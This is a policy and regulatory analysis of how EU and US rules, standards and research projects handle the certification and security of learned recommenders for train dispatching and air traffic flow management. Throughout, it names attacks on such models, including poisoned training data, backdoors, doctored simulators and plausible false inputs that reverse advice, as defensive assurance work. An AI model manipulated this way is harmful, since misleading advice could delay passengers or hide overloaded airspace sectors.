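As of December 2026, no authority in the European Union or the United States appears to require proof that an AI tool recommending train dispatching or air traffic flow decisions can withstand attacks on its learned model. The EU's AI Act lists such attacks but does not apply directly to these tools. Aviation and railway rules apply to the organisations that use the tools, but focus on accidents. A tool that seems able to cause only delays may therefore get little outside review.

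### Products, organisations and changes

An authority may approve a piece of equipment, the organisation that runs it, or a change to a system already in use. On EU railways, a company that manages tracks, such as DB InfraGO, needs a safety authorisation from its national authority, which examines how the company controls risk. New trackside signalling needs a separate authorisation, which relies partly on checks by an independent body. A dispatching assistant enters service as a change to the way the railway already works, because it is normally not signalling.

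Under EU law, a railway planning a change first judges whether it affects safety. If it does not, the common European method for assessing risk (Regulation 402/2013) does not apply. If it does, the railway decides whether the change is significant, considering how new and complex it is, how bad a failure could be and how easily staff could reverse the change. Only a significant change needs the full hazard analysis and a report from an independent assessor.

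A railway could reasonably conclude that a tool like ADA-PMB has no effect on safety, because the signal setter checks each move and the interlocking blocks conflicting routes. In that case, no outside assessor would have to review it. DB InfraGO does not appear to have published how it classified the tool.

Air traffic organisations in the EU also need a certificate, and they must notify their authority when they plan to change their equipment or procedures. The authority then chooses which changes to review. Since 2023, separate rules have also required someone to vouch for the equipment:

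| Air traffic equipment | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| Equipment that helps controllers to separate aircraft or talk to pilots | EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, which issues a certificate |
| Equipment for navigation, surveillance and communication between ground stations | An approved design organisation, which declares that the equipment complies |
| Most other equipment, including tools for flow management | Usually the organisation that uses it, which issues a statement of compliance |

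A learned tool that advised controllers on keeping aircraft apart would need a certificate from EASA, but a European equivalent of SMART, the FAA's flow tool, would usually need only its user's own statement of compliance. The lighter requirement makes sense if the worst a flow tool can do is delay flights, but less sense if an attack could hide an overloaded sector.

Authorities also have to identify what an approval covers, which is harder for an AI system than for a railway signal. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) imagines officials buying face-recognition systems for two airports. The systems use the same models and pass the same tests, but one is faster. The officials consider them the same product, but the supplier disagrees. Ferrario argues that the AI Act has no criterion of its own for deciding whether two systems are the same and largely leaves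 the question to sector rules.

DB InfraGO has a similar problem because it runs several copies of ADA-PMB on different parts of the network. Even if the software is identical, the track layout, traffic and data feeds differ, so a good result near Frankfurt is only partial evidence about the line to Lindau. Ferrario's proposed test compares each system's purpose, its requirements and how well it meets them. If security were among the requirements, two copies of one model would fail the test if only one received authenticated data.

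### Article 15 of the AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* sets their requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The supplier must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the system must cope with errors, faults and inconsistencies.

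The article's fifth paragraph deals with attackers. A high-risk system must resist attempts by outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the supplier must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these attacks:

- corrupted training data (data poisoning)
- corrupted pre-trained components (model poisoning)
- inputs designed to make the model err
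- attacks on confidentiality
- exploitation of flaws in the model

This list covers most of the attacks that researchers have tried on learned controllers. The fake vehicles at the Cologne junction, for instance, were inputs designed to make the model err. The list fits reinforcement learning less well, because an agent trained in a simulator has no fixed set of training data, and a doctored simulator is not a pre-trained component. The list isn't exhaustive, and the general duty to resist outsiders should cover a doctored simulator, but a supplier who only checked the listed attacks could miss this one.

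Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical thresholds, so a supplier cannot learn from it whether a dispatching tool should withstand a false delay of 25 seconds or 400, or how quickly it should recover. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis of the article, interprets robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and identifies difficulties in applying the wording to machine learning.

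Harmonised standards should supply the missing detail, but they are late. These are European technical standards cited in the EU's Official Journal, and a supplier who follows them is presumed by law to have met the requirements they cover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, so no supplier has to comply with Article 15 yet.

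The Omnibus also clarifies that a high-risk AI system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets those of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. This applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers Article 15's requirements. A declaration that covers only passwords and software updates would not show whether a model can resist false train position data.

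### Whether the Act binds transport recommenders

An AI system can become high-risk through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, or through Annex I, which lists EU laws on regulated products. Neither route makes Article 15 apply directly to a railway or air traffic recommender.

Annex III includes safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Road is the only form of transport in that category. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, adds that AI in railway and aviation products may still become high-risk through Annex I.

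The Annex I route applies when an AI system is a product covered by one of the listed laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Section B of the annex lists the directive on railway interoperability. It also lists the EU's main aviation regulation, but only for the design, production and sale of unmanned aircraft and their equipment. A flow management tool is not among the listed products.

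Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI systems in Section B products from nearly all of the AI Act, including Article 15, and leaves the requirements to sector rules. Under Article 106, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes railway specifications for AI safety components. Article 108 sets the same duty for aviation, including for rules on air traffic service providers and their equipment, although Annex I does not list that equipment.

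The Omnibus kept this arrangement and extended it to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, including those on air operations and air traffic controllers. These amendments have applied since 27 July 2026. But the obligation to take the requirements into account has no effect on a control room until the Commission adopts a rule, and the Commission may adapt the requirements when it does.

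The Omnibus also lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in Section B products. The developer and the national authority must agree on a plan, and the tests may check the system against the Act's requirements, including Article 15. A railway developer could therefore test a product against Article 15 before any railway rule required it to comply.

The classification of a recommender as a "safety component" still determines whether future sector rules have to take Article 15 into account. Under the Omnibus, a system used solely to improve performance or efficiency does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), danger does not include purely financial loss, minor service degradation, or inconvenience without a safety hazard. These exclusions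 would usually cover a late train.

The draft guidelines' railway example is AI on board a train that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments, which is very different from a dispatching assistant. An air traffic flow tool is harder to classify, because a failure that hid an overloaded sector would make the controllers' work more dangerous. The draft guidelines require more than a theoretical possibility of danger, so the classification would depend on how well other safeguards limited the overload.

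The draft's examples for other infrastructure suggest how the European Commission might reason. A road system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but one that only analyses traffic without directly triggering changes is not. A program that forecasts electricity grid imbalances under human supervision is also not high-risk. Wrong forecasts could affect the grid's stability, but the program has no direct link to that harm.

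That reasoning relies heavily on the person in between, but people often follow wrong advice, as in the ship-steering experiment by Pharmer and colleagues. The European Commission invited comments on its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) until 23 July 2026. Even a final version would not bind the courts.

| System | Probable position under the AI Act | Main source of binding requirements |
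|---|---|---|
| Dispatching recommender above an independent interlocking | Not high-risk | Railway safety law and general cybersecurity law |
| AI on board a train that prevents collisions | High-risk, but exempt from most of the Act | Railway rules, once they incorporate the Act's requirements |
| Air traffic flow recommender | Not a product listed in Annex I | Aviation law |
| AI that adjusts road traffic lights for a designated critical operator | High-risk | The AI Act itself, from December 2027 |

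An operator whose tool is not high-risk still has some duties under the Act. For example, it must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though it need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. That duty does not require the operator to train staff with falsified recommendations.

### Aviation security under Part-IS

Part-IS, the EU's information-security requirements for aviation organisations, comes from two regulations (Akyurek, 2026, *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*). Delegated Regulation 2022/1645 has applied since October 2025 to aircraft designers, manufacturers and airports, among others. Implementing Regulation 2023/203 has applied since February 2026 to organisations including airlines and air traffic service providers.

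An organisation under Part-IS must find its information-security risks, reduce the unacceptable ones, and be able to detect and recover from incidents. It must also manage risks from contractors. The authority examines this management system and does not test each program. An inspector could ask how an air traffic provider protects a recommender's training data, but no clause specifically requires the provider to address poisoned data or false inputs.

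Part-IS covers risks that could affect aviation safety. An organisation could argue that the rules do not cover a false weather forecast that only delays flights, even if the delays are expensive. It would be much harder to exclude an attack that hid an overloaded sector. The same false data feed might cause either result, so an organisation that assessed only the delays might overlook the safety risk.

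### Learning assurance

Developers of conventional air traffic software show that it is sound by tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. This doesn't work well for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from weights learned from data, and no line of code corresponds to "delay these eight flights". Learning assurance is EASA's term for evidence that the learning process was sound, so that the finished model meets its requirements and will perform adequately on new data.

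The main text is the second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. Suppose a supplier trains a model to predict how many flights will enter a sector over the next two hours. To follow the paper, the supplier would first define the conditions in which the model should work, including traffic levels, seasons and weather. It would then show that its data covered those conditions and that the recorded flight counts were correct.

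The supplier would document how it trained the model and measure its performance on data kept out of training. It would also test how the model behaved with unusual or disturbed inputs. After installation, it would check that the model produced the same outputs on the control centre's computers, because converting a network to run on different hardware can change its results.

Much of this evidence would also help against an attacker. If the supplier can trace every flight record to its source, an outsider has fewer chances to add false ones unnoticed. But neither good scores on data not used in training nor training records would reliably reveal a backdoor.

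EASA's guidance therefore treats security separately. EASA expects applicants to identify information-security risks that could affect safety, including those specific to AI, reduce them, and check that the measures work. This is the closest European aviation comes to a requirement about attacks on the model itself. Like Part-IS, it covers only risks that could affect safety, and it sets no minimum level of resistance to attack.

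The second issue did not cover reinforcement learning. The developer of a reinforcement learning agent has to show that the simulator and the rewards were sound, not just that a fixed data set was. If the simulator never included a closed runway, the agent's millions of practice decisions would provide no evidence of how it would handle one.

EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that does cover reinforcement learning, along with symbolic AI, in which people write explicit rules. It also adds "advanced automation", where the person responsible may be at a remote site or absent from the operation. EASA accepted comments until 12 August 2026. The paper is guidance, so including reinforcement learning means that EASA is working out what evidence to request, not that it has accepted an agent for a control room.

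### From EASA's guidance to rules

EASA has also begun to write rules. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, describe the task as a response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements and a way to enable the use of AI in aviation. Because the Act applies to air traffic only through sector rules, Article 15 could eventually take effect in European control centres through this work.

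EASA published its first proposal in November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that it provides a general framework and allows for controlled experiments with AI in lower-risk areas. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to bring the framework into the rules for each part of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the training trade press, lists air traffic management among the areas that EASA's guidelines cover.

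Because a proposal is not binding, a developer who wants approval now has to agree with the authority on what evidence is suitable. Waller's presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows the current phase of the agency's AI work, which includes the rulemaking, running from 2024 to 2027. A supplier that waits for the final rules could avoid some wasted work, but would have little chance to learn what evidence an assessor finds convincing.

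Two industry groups, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have been preparing a joint standard, designated ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. It describes how to develop a learned component so that the developer can justify it to an authority, with steps for data, training and installation. The first edition was designed mainly for supervised learning models that are trained before use, so it does not suit reinforcement learning well.

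Before a standard such as ED-324/ARP6983 can support an approval, an authority has to accept it as a way to meet a rule, and the developer then has to show that it followed the standard. No authority appears to have approved an air traffic recommender on this basis. The evidence for such an approval would mostly concern how the developer built the model, so a separate security assessment would still have to address attackers who falsify live data.

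### The FAA's approach

The FAA both regulates aviation and runs American air traffic control, so it is SMART's customer as well as the authority that approves it. The part of the FAA that handles traffic assesses the safety risk of a new tool. A separate FAA safety office oversees this work and must approve some types of change. Another official authorises the system's security. These internal reviews can be rigorous, but outsiders see little of them.

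The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed while in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Tests that developers run before a model enters service go out of date if the model keeps changing. The roadmap favours starting with lower-risk uses and working within existing aviation rules where possible.

This is a sensible order for developing methods, but it sets no test that a flow tool has to pass. It also leaves open how often a supplier could replace a "learned" model before the FAA should treat it as a changing one. A tool with a fixed model that was retrained every week would change as much over a year as many tools that learn continuously.

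### Railway safety levels

Railway engineers mainly use a family of European standards to show that a system is safe. EN 50126 covers safety and reliability from design to retirement, EN 50716 covers software, and EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems. They grade safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL, and each level has a range of tolerable rates for dangerous failures. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by engineers at the train and signalling manufacturer Alstom, gives these ranges:

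| Safety integrity level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour, for each function |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

On the Copenhagen Metro, for example, the interlocking is at level 4 and the control of train doors is at level 3. A level 4 function may fail dangerously at most about once in 11,000 years, or about once in 110,000 years at the strict end of the range.

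The Alstom paper contrasts these rates with the accuracy targets of AI models, which are typically 80 to 99 per cent. A model that makes one decision a minute and is right 99 per cent of the time makes 0.6 errors an hour. That is 60,000 times the highest rate for level 1 and 60 million times the highest rate for level 4.

The gap is real, but the figures measure different things. A wrong answer from a dispatching tool is rarely a dangerous failure, because the interlocking still prevents conflicting routes. The comparison is fairer when AI is the only system checking the track for obstacles.

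Neither figure is much use against attackers, who could cause the same failure every morning at eight.

Traditional software tests also have gaps when engineers apply them to AI. One common method measures how much of the code the tests have run, but running every line of a neural network's code shows very little about its decisions. The Alstom paper cites a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which recommends safeguards in the system's design, robust training, and monitoring while the system runs. A fuller document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in preparation when the paper was written.

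Another part of the evidence is the operational design domain, a written statement of the conditions in which an AI system should work. For a dispatching agent, this might include the lines it covers, the number of trains and the kinds of disruption. DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a German specification from 2025, describes how to maintain such a statement for railway AI. Staff could use the statement to switch the agent off when traffic left the stated range, but a false 25-second delay would fall within that range and so would not prompt them to act.

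### Railway security levels

Security has its own standard and its own levels. CLC/TS 50701, a European technical specification, adapts the IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems to railways. A railway divides its equipment into zones, controls the links between them, and sets a target level for each zone according to the attacker it wants to withstand:

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
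| 1 | Someone who causes a breach casually or by accident |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of such systems |
| 4 | An attacker with sophisticated methods, extensive resources and strong motivation |

A safety integrity level of 4 is unrelated to a security level of 4. The safety integrity level limits how often a function may fail dangerously, while the security level describes how capable an attacker the system should resist.

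These levels are more useful for a recommender than the safety standards are, because a railway can set a high security target for a tool that has no safety function. A railway that considers only accidents might put ADA-PMB in a lightly protected zone with office software, but one that also considers a morning of disrupted traffic across a region has good reason to choose a higher level.

The requirements behind the levels cover areas such as user accounts, software and message integrity, and recovery after an incident. They would make it harder to steal a dispatcher's password or replace a model file. They also include input checks, which should reject a report that a train is 400 hours late. But the zone around a model could still meet its target level even if a plausible false delay from a trusted account could make the model reverse its advice.

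CLC/TS 50701 is a specification, not a law, so suppliers usually have to follow it because a contract requires it or an authority expects it. The International Electrotechnical Commission has been preparing a worldwide successor, IEC 63452, which was still in draft in 2025. The successor should make it easier for suppliers to use one set of security evidence in several countries. It covers railway security in general, so a buyer that wants evidence about poisoned data or misleading inputs should ask for it separately.

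### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's NIS2 directive imposes security duties on larger organisations in important sectors, including railway infrastructure managers, train companies, airlines, airports and air traffic control operators. They must manage risks to their networks and information systems, including risks from suppliers and from how they buy and develop software. National laws put these duties into effect.

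Unlike Part-IS, NIS2 covers continuity of service as well as safety. An attack on a dispatching tool that delayed thousands of passengers could therefore matter under NIS2 even if it endangered nobody. However, the directive regulates the organisation and does not require an authority to examine a recommender before the railway starts using it. It also does not list attacks on machine learning.

The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to protect the programs, settings and data in their products against unauthorised changes, and to handle vulnerabilities after sale. Some reporting duties began in September 2026, but most of the law applies from 11 December 2027. The rule on unauthorised changes should cover a model file. It is less clear what a manufacturer would have to do about false inputs that are correctly formatted and authenticated.

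The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that a manufacturer supplies on the market, so it would cover a recommender that a supplier sold to several railways, but probably not the same program if a railway developed it purely for its own use. The Act exempts products certified under the main aviation regulation. A flow tool that has only its user's statement of compliance has no such certificate, so the exemption may not apply to it.

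### Is railway AI confined to non-safety-critical uses?

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* states that railways currently apply AI only to uses that are not safety-critical, because of strict standards and regulations. The paper comes from employees of a train and signalling manufacturer, who are well placed to know what suppliers can get approved. But it reviews methods and does not survey railways, and a manufacturer that wants clearer rules has an interest in presenting the current ones as an obstacle.

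The claim fits ADA-PMB and KI Dispo, which only advise people, and the KI-LOK experiment, where error rates were still too high for certification. It is about modern AI, which learns from data. The paper also mentions a 1991 expert system for interlocking, but that system used rules that people could read.

The paper suggests that many railway applications are high-risk under the AI Act, giving critical infrastructure as an example of the category. That may be right for AI that detects obstacles or prevents collisions, but it is probably wrong for a dispatching recommender, because the Act's infrastructure category leaves out railways and the product route requires a safety component.

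An attack on an AI system that isn't safety-critical can still do harm, since delays to passengers and freight can be costly even without an accident. Keeping AI out of safety functions protects passengers from its worst errors, but it also means the AI doesn't go through the close examination that assessors give safety functions.

The paper recommends monitoring robustness, operating limits and explanations together while a model is in use. It also suggests that a system pass a decision to a slower method or to a person when it can prove only a very small robustness radius for its recommendation, which would suit a dispatching tool well. Close decisions would then get more attention, but an attacker could try to flood the dispatcher with requests by creating many of them.

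### Requirements about attacks on the model

None of these regimes appears to have an established method for accepting a reinforcement learning agent in a railway or air traffic control room. EASA's proposed third issue comes closest. The Omnibus includes a code for AI systems that "learn from their environment", but the code only describes the expertise of bodies that assess AI systems under the Act. Those bodies assess biometric systems and products in Section A of Annex I, which does not include railways or aviation.

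Deutsche Bahn is nevertheless introducing KI Dispo, which uses reinforcement learning. It can do so because the tool only gives advice. Even without an accepted method, a railway can use a learned agent if the agent stays outside the functions that need approval.

| Regime | Requirement about attacks on the model itself | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Measures against poisoned data and components, misleading inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws | High-risk duties not yet applicable; reaches rail and air traffic only through sector rules |
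| EASA's concept paper | Identify and reduce AI-specific security risks that affect safety | Guidance; third issue proposed in 2026 |
| EASA's AI rules | Intended to respond to the AI Act's high-risk requirements | Proposals |
| Part-IS | None specific; covers any information-security risk to aviation safety | In force |
| EU rules on air traffic equipment | None specific to learned models | In force |
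| ED-324/ARP6983 | Mainly evidence about data, training and installation | Useful for approval only where an authority accepts it |
| FAA reviews | No published requirement for flow recommenders | Internal safety and security reviews apply |
| EN 50126, EN 50716 and EN 50129 | None specific to learned models | In use for safety functions |
| CLC/TS 50701 | Protects the accounts, software and links around the model | In use; IEC 63452 intended to succeed it |
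| NIS2 | General security duties for the operator | In force through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Protection of programs and data against tampering | Most duties start in December 2027 |

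## Why proof-of-concept projects leave certification out

A team building a proof of concept has little to gain from applying for certification, because no authority has settled how to approve a reinforcement learning agent for a railway or air traffic control room. Most of the usual reasons for leaving certification out justify not applying for a certificate, but they are much weaker reasons for not recording what an assessor would need later. That record takes little work to keep during a project and can be hard to reconstruct afterwards.

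### What projects publish about certification

*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) is a questionnaire that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote for developers to assess their own systems. One security question begins "Is the AI system certified for cybersecurity" and offers compliance with specific security standards as an alternative. Another is "Did you inform end-users of the duration of security coverage and updates?", with a follow-up about how long the developer expects to provide updates. A developer can honestly answer no to both questions, and the expert group does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI is trustworthy.

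AI4REALNET has good reason to answer these questions. Its objectives, published by CORDIS, include resilience, safety and security as core requirements. Leyli-abadi and colleagues adapted ALTAI for the project by turning its questions into design requirements, and they assigned a regulatory officer to check decisions against established standards. The project's survey, *Industry-driven use cases*, also asked outsiders about threats, vulnerabilities and relevant standards.

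The project's public summaries do not include its answers to ALTAI's questions on certification and updates for either railways or air traffic. The project clearly thought about security, since the CORDIS report on the year to September 2025 covers simulated cyberattacks, but the report doesn't mention certification or security maintenance. The project's position paper, *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024), has sections on reinforcement learning, explanations and learning between humans and AI, but none on certification, updates or maintenance. These documents don't show whether the project decided against certification or left the decision to whoever uses the software next.

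Even projects devoted to cybersecurity may postpone certification. Europe's Rail, the EU's railway research partnership, released a cybersecurity specification in April 2026. Its *SP SEC Release Note Cybersecurity Specification V1.1* (2026) leaves both certification and CE conformity, which products need for sale in the EU, to future work. The partnership had to check the specification against a January 2025 draft of the railway security standard IEC 63452 because the final version was not ready.

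CISSAN, a project that built a platform for detecting attacks on connected sensors and industrial equipment, compared its components with existing security standards. Many already followed the standards, but some were still prototypes that would need further hardening, certification or other compliance work before use. The project also stopped before certification, but it told potential users what was missing.

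The claim that proof-of-concept projects "often" leave certification out rests on examples like these, not on a count of papers. One exception is *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021), which answers ALTAI's questions for SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. It concludes that SMIRK must obtain automotive cybersecurity certification, including outside audits for poisoned data and attempts to extract the model, and that its supplier must provide security patches for as long as any SMIRK system is in use. The supplier was fictional, so nobody had to budget for the patches, but a real supplier could use the answers as a list of what it would have to do.

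### The reasons for leaving it out

A prototype is built to test an idea, and preparing evidence for a certification authority is wasted effort if the idea fails. For example, if a learned agent dispatches trains worse than a railway's existing optimisation software, there is no reason to check whether it meets a security standard.

How far this excuses a project depends on what it claims to have tested. A simulator can show that an agent reschedules 80 trains quickly, but not that the agent is secure enough for critical infrastructure, because security also depends on networks, accounts and staff that the simulator leaves out. A project that promises security as a core requirement should therefore state which aspects of security its experiments cover.

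Certification also needs a fixed system in a defined setting, but a prototype may change every week. Borg and colleagues cite the machine learning principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Retraining a network on a few more images can change its answers to others, so earlier test results, and any assessment based on them, may no longer apply.

Still, every repeatable experiment has a fixed version and setting. The first planned version of SMIRK was meant to work only on a straight road, in perfect conditions, with one pedestrian. These limits would make it useless as a product, but they clearly define the conditions behind the results, and the plan is to relax them in later versions. Researchers using Flatland could likewise record the number of trains, the kinds of breakdown and the exact version of the agent.

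The best reason not to seek a certificate now is that reinforcement learning agents have no accepted standard. A team can't show that it complies with a method nobody has agreed on, and using a standard written for another kind of model could produce a lot of paperwork about the wrong risks.

But the gap is mainly in the learned component. Railway security standards already cover the accounts, software and links around it. Teams can also compare their work with draft standards, as Europe's Rail did. One draft they could use is CEN's *prEN 18282*, a European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, which reached the enquiry stage in May 2026. The final text may differ, so teams might have to redo some of this work.

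Research can also help to fill the gap, since the people writing a standard would have little evidence to use if every project waited for it to be finished. safe.trAIn (2025), a German project on driverless regional trains, found no safety standard for railway AI that interprets its surroundings, unclear requirements for assessing it, and no established tools, and made these problems part of its research. According to *safe.trAIn* by DIN, the German standards body, railway companies, suppliers, researchers and testing organisations worked together on standardised test methods and on connecting AI development with railway approval.

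Money is a more practical obstacle, because grants usually end before maintenance begins. AI4REALNET runs for 42 months, until the end of March 2027. SEC-AIRSPACE, an exploratory project on cyber risks in air traffic management, lasted 30 months and cost about €1 million, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SEC-AIRSPACE*. According to the CORDIS summary, the project's main benefit is expected only when organisations across the air traffic supply chain apply the results.

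According to the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, three of SEC-AIRSPACE's nine partners are now working on ATM-RARE, a project on rare but severe failures in air traffic that runs until November 2028. Their continued collaboration preserves some of the knowledge from SEC-AIRSPACE, but a grant for new research does not necessarily pay for patches to the earlier project's software.

AI4REALNET publishes code openly, so its software may stay available long after the funding ends. A supplier could copy an agent in 2028 without knowing whether anyone still maintains it. Researchers could answer ALTAI's question about updates with an end date, such as "until 31 March 2027", without promising 20 years of patches. The project's code page, *AI4REALNET*, already offers a way to report vulnerabilities and a contact address for the people in charge, so an end date would be a small addition.

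The final reason is that an experiment in a simulator endangers nobody, but its code, trained models and conclusions can be used outside the simulator. The grid tool GridOptions was already in a control room when Leyli-abadi and colleagues described a comprehensive risk assessment as a fundamental first step towards securing its long-term use. The grid operator may well have done its own security review.

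A system can also move quickly from trial to daily use, as SMART did, which leaves little time to collect evidence that nobody planned for.

### What the grid study assumed to be secure

A sensible limit on an experiment can leave out much of the security question, as in the robustness study by Tjhay and colleagues. Their perturbation agents attacked only the inputs of a learned grid agent. The researchers assumed that the model and its rewards sat in "cyber-safe" IT systems and that commands travelled through well-protected operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment.

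Testing one attack route at a time makes sense because researchers couldn't tell which change had caused the damage if an attacker changed the inputs, the model and the commands all at once. Tjhay and colleagues also set out to fill a regulatory gap, since the AI Act requires robustness without detailing how to measure it. They stated their assumption openly, so other researchers can test it.

But an assessor could not accept the assumption as evidence. Each part of it is something that a security assessment would have to establish:

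| Assumption | Attack it leaves out | Evidence an assessor might want |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change the model | Replacing the file or altering a few weights | Restricted accounts, a fingerprint check whenever the model loads, a test by hired intruders |
| Nobody can change the rewards | Corrupting the training code or simulator | Reviewed changes, clean copies of the software, a log of every training run |
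| Commands arrive unaltered | Changing an instruction after the agent has chosen it | Authenticated messages, comparison of what the agent sent with what the equipment received |

The gaps in the FAA's baseline controls show that operators can't take these protections for granted. Installing an AI tool may also weaken a previously secure network, because the tool needs new connections to data and staff. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, analyses risks across the whole system around a model because deployment can open new paths of attack.

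The assumption that the IT system is safe is also hard to reconcile with the study's two stronger attackers, which need extensive access to the model or a good copy of it. A real attacker might get that copy by stealing it from the same IT system. Stealing a file is easier than replacing it unnoticed, so both assumptions can hold, but only if the system protects the model better against changes than against copying.

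Many sensor readings reach a control room through operational technology, and an intruder who can alter a reading inside that network may be able to alter a command there as well. The assumption that an attacker can alter inputs but not commands is therefore more convincing for data that can be falsified from outside, such as satellite positions, than for train priorities stored in a railway's own database.

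How much a good result is worth depends on whether the assumption holds. If $p_i$ is the yearly chance of a successful attack by route $i$ and $h_i$ is the delay it would cause, the expected delay per year is

$$D = \sum_i p_i h_i$$

Suppose that each year false inputs have a 4 per cent chance of causing 10,000 minutes of delay, and a replaced model and altered commands each have a 1 per cent chance of causing 30,000 minutes. The expected annual delay is then 400 + 300 + 300 = 1,000 minutes. If better training halves the delay from false inputs, the total falls by 20 per cent, to 800 minutes. If the model and commands really were secure, only the 400 minutes from false inputs would remain, and the same training would cut the total by half.

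These numbers are invented, and a railway would struggle to estimate the real ones. But the calculation shows why researchers shouldn't present a 50 per cent improvement against false inputs as a 50 per cent improvement in security.

### HUCAN's alternative

Some aviation researchers think projects should consider certification almost from the start. In *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues present the results of a SESAR project that ran from 2022 to 2026 and developed a "certification-aware" way to design automation for air traffic management. Developers identify what an authority would eventually want and use it to improve the design while it is still easy to change. The prototype itself doesn't have to be certified.

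The method tracks a technology's maturity in technology readiness levels (TRLs), from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a system proven in operation. Developers also rate how ready the technology is for the people who will use it. A tool that works well in a simulator can still be far from ready for controllers if they can't understand its advice.

Lanzi and colleagues warn that applying certification rules late can lead to expensive redesigns or even prevent approval. Castagna and colleagues, for example, assumed flawless communication when they trained railway agents in Flatland. If an assessor later asked what would happen when one train sent a false path, developers might have to change what the agents share and retrain all of them.

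HUCAN's assessment has seven steps, which a team would repeat as the design matured. For a tool that recommends how to spread flights between sectors, they might look like this:

1. Agree on the scope and on what counts as acceptable. For example, the tool must not hide an overload of more than two flights.
2. Describe the whole system, including the staff who use it, and write down the assumptions.
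3. List what can vary, from ordinary sensor errors and slow reactions to equipment failures and extreme weather.
4. Build critical scenarios from these conditions, such as a storm during which late departure data hides six extra flights.
5. Assess the scenarios for safety, security, efficiency and other areas of performance.
6. Compare the results with the limits from the first step, then redesign the tool or move on to a more mature version.
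7. If the results are too uncertain, collect better evidence and repeat the assessment.

The second step would show an assumption like the grid study's to everyone involved, including the operator who knows whether it is true. For the third step, Lanzi and colleagues give only examples of accidents or normal variation, so a team worried about cyberattacks would have to add an attacker who deliberately picks the worst moment.

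The project's toolbox of 15 methods does include a quick scan for safety and security problems and SecRAM, SESAR's method for assessing security risks. Teams can use the scan from TRL 1 and SecRAM from TRL 2, before they have a finished product.

### EASA's guidance and SESAR's security method

HUCAN also compared the second issue of EASA's guidance on machine learning with the way SESAR projects already work. For security, the two differ in ways that matter to a project developing a flow recommender:

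| | EASA's guidance | SESAR's method |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Information security, especially of AI components and their data | Information, physical and operational security, including links between services |
| Harm considered | Mainly safety | Safety, performance, economic, environmental and reputational harm |
| Remaining risk | No strict thresholds; depends on context | High risks not acceptable; medium risks need written justification |
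| Link to maturity | None directly | Requirements develop from TRL 2 to TRL 8 |
| Testing of protections | Early tests of AI-specific protections | Tests mainly near the end, around TRL 8, with documents earlier |

A false forecast that delayed 100 flights without endangering anyone could matter a lot under SESAR's method but might barely count under EASA's. EASA's guidance has the better schedule for testing a model against attacks, because a team that first tested its defences at TRL 8 might have to retrain a nearly finished product. A project could reasonably take its list of harms from SESAR and its early tests from EASA.

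Lanzi and colleagues suggest that SecRAM could become an accepted way to meet EASA's security objectives. SESAR would first have to add AI-specific assets, threats and countermeasures to its catalogues and link them to the regulations. The edition of SecRAM they cite dates from 2017. A project that used the existing catalogues unchanged could therefore complete the procedure and still overlook a poisoned training set.

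The HUCAN team asked representatives of most ongoing SESAR projects involving AI what they needed, then presented its proposals to experts from industry, research and regulators, including EASA. The experts generally found the approach sound and useful. They liked that it added certification to performance areas aviation already uses, instead of requiring an entirely new procedure. Developers and the organisations that would install the systems were more critical. They found the process hard to apply and wanted operational guidelines, as well as tools better suited to industrial testing.

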